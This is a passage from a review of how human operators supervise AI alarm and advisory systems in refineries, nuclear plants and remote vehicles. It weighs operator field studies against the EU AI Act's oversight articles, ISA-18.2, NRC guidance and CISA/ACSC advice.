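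The closest measure of decisions in these reports is the number of alerts that operators acted on. It doesn't show what the operators did, whether they would have done it anyway, or how they handled the other alerts. Even a complete log would be hard to interpret, because if an operator cuts steam use after a warning and the pressure stays up, either the warning was false or she prevented the dip. To separate the two, the refinery could first run the model for some months without showing operators its forecasts, then compare the forecasts with what happened.

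The assistant's developers are also developing software to help operators respond to alarms that have already sounded. At Port Arthur, a second program covers more than 300 measurement points and advises operators on alarms using past events, past responses and plant diagrams. The refinery's experts checked and approved its advice. Klein said the program was most valuable to new operators, and the refinery is still evaluating it. The software for Chevron will search historical data for actions that returned the process to normal, according to Digital Refining's *Honeywell and Chevron collaborate on AI assisted solutions for refining processes*.

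Advice from such a program can be wrong because it is based on past records. If an alarm usually clears by itself after five minutes, and operators usually open a valve while they wait, the records will link opening the valve with the alarm clearing, even though the valve had no effect. A fault that has never happened before won't be in the records, but may resemble one that is. New operators have the most to gain from the advice but are the least able to recognise when it doesn't apply.

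Even figures of this kind are hard to find for electricity grids, railways and remotely supervised vehicles. *Alarm flood reduction in critical infrastructures* (2025) describes operators of energy and traffic systems who see alarms from isolated components but not how those components depend on each other. It sets out a plan for research on the problem but reports no results from a working system.

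### How nuclear operators reshape their displays

Operators look for information themselves as well as waiting for an interface to present it. Mumaw, Roth and colleagues (2000), in *There Is More to Monitoring a Nuclear Power Plant*, observed and interviewed operators at two Canadian nuclear plants during normal operation. These control rooms were busy, unlike the displays in the vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cited. According to the paper, monitoring was hard because operators had to find and follow up the readings that mattered among many changes that did not.

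The operators had learned to cope by making important information stand out, reducing meaningless changes and creating information that the designers had not provided. In *Finishing the Interface Design*, Roth describes this as operators completing the designers' work, and considers monitoring closer to problem-solving than to vigilance.

An operator filling a tank might move an alarm limit so that the alarm sounds when the tank is nearly full. The alarm then marks an expected event, and if it has not sounded after half an hour, she knows to look at the tank. But if she forgets to move the limit back, the next shift will not know what the alarm means. An interface could avoid this by letting her set a labelled reminder that disappears once the tank is full and alerts her if the tank is not full by a time she chooses.

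In a follow-up study, *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain?*, Vicente, Roth and Mumaw (2001) watched 11 operators for about 88 hours in a newer, computer-based control room. The operators used many of the same strategies but had to carry them out differently. A designer who replaces an old control room should therefore find out which informal tricks the operators rely on, since the new screens may make some of them impossible.

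These studies are good evidence of what operators do, because the researchers watched them at work. They don't show that the strategies help operators catch faults, and they cover only three control rooms in one industry.

### What operators say they want

Interviews suggest that people who work with industrial alarms need help most after an alarm has sounded. For *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) interviewed 18 practitioners who protect such systems from attack. The practitioners often struggled to diagnose alarms and had little trust in vendors' technology. The paper's full title refers to operators, but their 2024 poster on the project describes a wider group that includes engineers, vendors and consultants.

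Plant operators also want to know whether a fault or an attack caused an alert. In interviews for *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (2020), operators and security researchers said they would respond differently to each. One interviewee saw "no need to shut the whole system under assumption of attack" when a part might have failed. The ranked lists that attribution methods produce may correctly name a level sensor, for example, but they don't show whether the sensor is broken or someone is falsifying its readings.

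Researchers studying remotely supervised vehicles have mostly asked people to imagine the operator's job. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) reports a study in which nine experts imagined being remote operators whose vehicle needed help. Five considered driving it remotely and four considered assisting it. The experts judged which information should stay on the screen at each stage, but not which information an operator should be able to open on request.

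*Introducing ROADS* (2025) draws on several earlier studies of remote vehicles. One recommended that the interface emphasise why the vehicle needs a person to take over. Another based its requirements on 18 interviews, and only half of the interviewees had any experience of remote control. A third tested an interface for a public transport control centre and found it suitable, but some of the suggested improvements were about the interface showing too much information. People may ask for each item separately but find it overwhelming to see them all on one screen.

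Experience can also change how operators respond to alerts. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) reviews 12 articles on supervising automation, including a study of remote ship monitoring. Skilled ship operators were better at avoiding unnecessary action, even with several alarms sounding. An experienced operator may therefore want a short alert and direct access to the ship's data, while a beginner may want advice. The review also cites an estimate that people in automated vehicles often need about 27 seconds to recover from another task before taking over. If so, an explanation that appears ten seconds before a collision would often come too late.

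All these requests help designers choose what to test, but they are not evidence of a benefit. The first RoboLeader experiment showed that the display people trust most can be a poor one.

### What the EU AI Act asks of an interface

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), these include safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Software that warns a waterworks about dangerous pressure could qualify. The refinery assistant probably would not qualify under this heading, because oil refining is not on the list. A recital in the 2024 Act also excludes components used only for cybersecurity, which would leave out some of the attack detectors researchers have tested.

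The Act's direct requirements do not apply to many of the machines that operators supervise. The Act leaves the details for drones, cars, trains and marine equipment to separate product laws. The 2026 amendment moved machinery into the same group, so the European Commission must now write the high-risk requirements into the machinery rules (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*).

The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply to critical infrastructure from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into products that remain under the full regime. Evidence on how these rules affect operators will therefore not be available for some time.

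Article 13, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, "to interpret a system’s output and use it appropriately". The provider must also supply clear and complete instructions that state the system's accuracy. A buyer could use this requirement to obtain some of the figures missing from the refinery publications. But a company can have excellent instructions on file that its operators have never read.

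Article 14 comes closer to the operator. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, under which the design, including the interface, must allow people to oversee the system effectively. The provider must enable the people assigned to this task, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance
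- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

The duty to monitor covers what is happening. In principle it also covers silent failures, since a failed alarm path is a dysfunction, but the article does not mention overdue events or stale data. A system could have a prominent stop button without showing the operator any reason to press it. The duty on interpretation covers why the system reports what it does, but it does not require an explanation of each alert or a test of whether that explanation is faithful.

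The wording on automation bias requires only that people be able to remain aware of the tendency. It does not require that they make fewer errors as a result of the bias, so a provider might argue that a paragraph in the training material is enough. A general warning can help, as Rassin's did with absent clues, but an operator who knows about automation bias still needs evidence to tell wrong reports from right ones.

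*Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the requirement would be hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. An operator may accept a wrong report because her employer has given her 12 vehicles to watch, and the provider cannot change that. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) identifies only one explicit employer duty that directly concerns oversight, which is to assign it to competent people with the necessary training and authority.

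The Act requires providers to test their systems and to document the oversight measures those systems need. It does not require a trial with operators or set a minimum share of wrong outputs that operators must catch. Regulators can cite the word "effectively" to ask for evidence of how well operators catch wrong outputs, and technical standards could specify what evidence is required.

### Alarm standards and government guidance

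Alarm standards respond to an older problem, the growth in the number of alarms after plants replaced panels of lights with software. Adding an alarm became almost free, and Control Global's *Fitting the Workplace to the Worker* reports that plants commonly went from 150 alarm lights to more than 2,000 software alarms.

ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, is meant to reverse this by reserving alarms for conditions that need a timely response. For each alarm, the plant has to establish what could go wrong, what the operator should do and how long she has, and it should remove any alarm that requires no action. The plant also has to keep track of the alarms it has suppressed or taken out of service, which helps operators judge what the absence of an alarm means. The standard treats about six alarms an hour as probably acceptable for one operator and about 12 as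 the most she can manage. These limits make it more likely that she can respond, but a plant can meet them even if its operators misdiagnose the alarms.

The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, goes into much more detail. Its staff use the guidelines in NUREG-0700 to review control-room interfaces, including displays, alarms and automation. Under these guidelines, a failed instrument should visibly change the display so that operators don't mistake invalid data for the plant's real condition. Under a companion document, NUREG-0711, trained crews should test the complete control room in a simulator, under conditions that include failures, against performance requirements set beforehand. The NRC has also issued guidance on studying decisions and perceptual skills that an observer can't easily see, which could help designers discover strategies like those Mumaw and colleagues found.

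The cybersecurity agencies of several governments have issued guidance on AI in industrial plants, power stations and similar facilities. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, from CISA and ASD's ACSC, advises owners to learn how often a system misses real events and what share of its alarms are false. The agencies also recommend training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or their own senses.

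The agencies encourage owners to ask for explanations but say it is an open question whether current techniques for producing them are adequate for industrial systems. They also advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because these models can produce false but plausible information.

Their worked example shows how easily an evaluation can leave out the operator. An imaginary company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company requires false alarms to be rare and to come with context, but it measures success by 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and 10% better equipment performance. With an AI that was usually right, it could meet all three targets even if its staff accepted every wrong recommendation.

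The rules and guidance cover the operator's three questions to different degrees:

| | What is happening? | What is not happening? | Why? | Is proof with operators required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Through information for the deployer | Not specifically | Output must be interpretable | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Yes | Dysfunctions, but not overdue events | Output must be interpretable | Not explicitly |
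| ISA-18.2 | Conditions that need a response | Records of suppressed alarms | Reasons for having each alarm | No, mainly alarm rates |
| NUREG-0700 and NUREG-0711 | In detail | Visible marking of failed data | Guidance on displays for automation | Yes, in simulator trials |
| CISA and ASD's ACSC | Monitoring of inputs and outputs | Rates of missed events | Encouraged where possible | No, but it recommends testing the AI |

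The strongest of these requirements is a simulator trial before a nuclear control room opens, though it has the same limits as other simulator studies. Software that learns from data is harder to test this way, because the plant may change after the trial. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that models can become less accurate when production processes change, and recommend that owners keep testing them. If a model's errors change, operators may also need a new trial, because they may not recognise the new errors.
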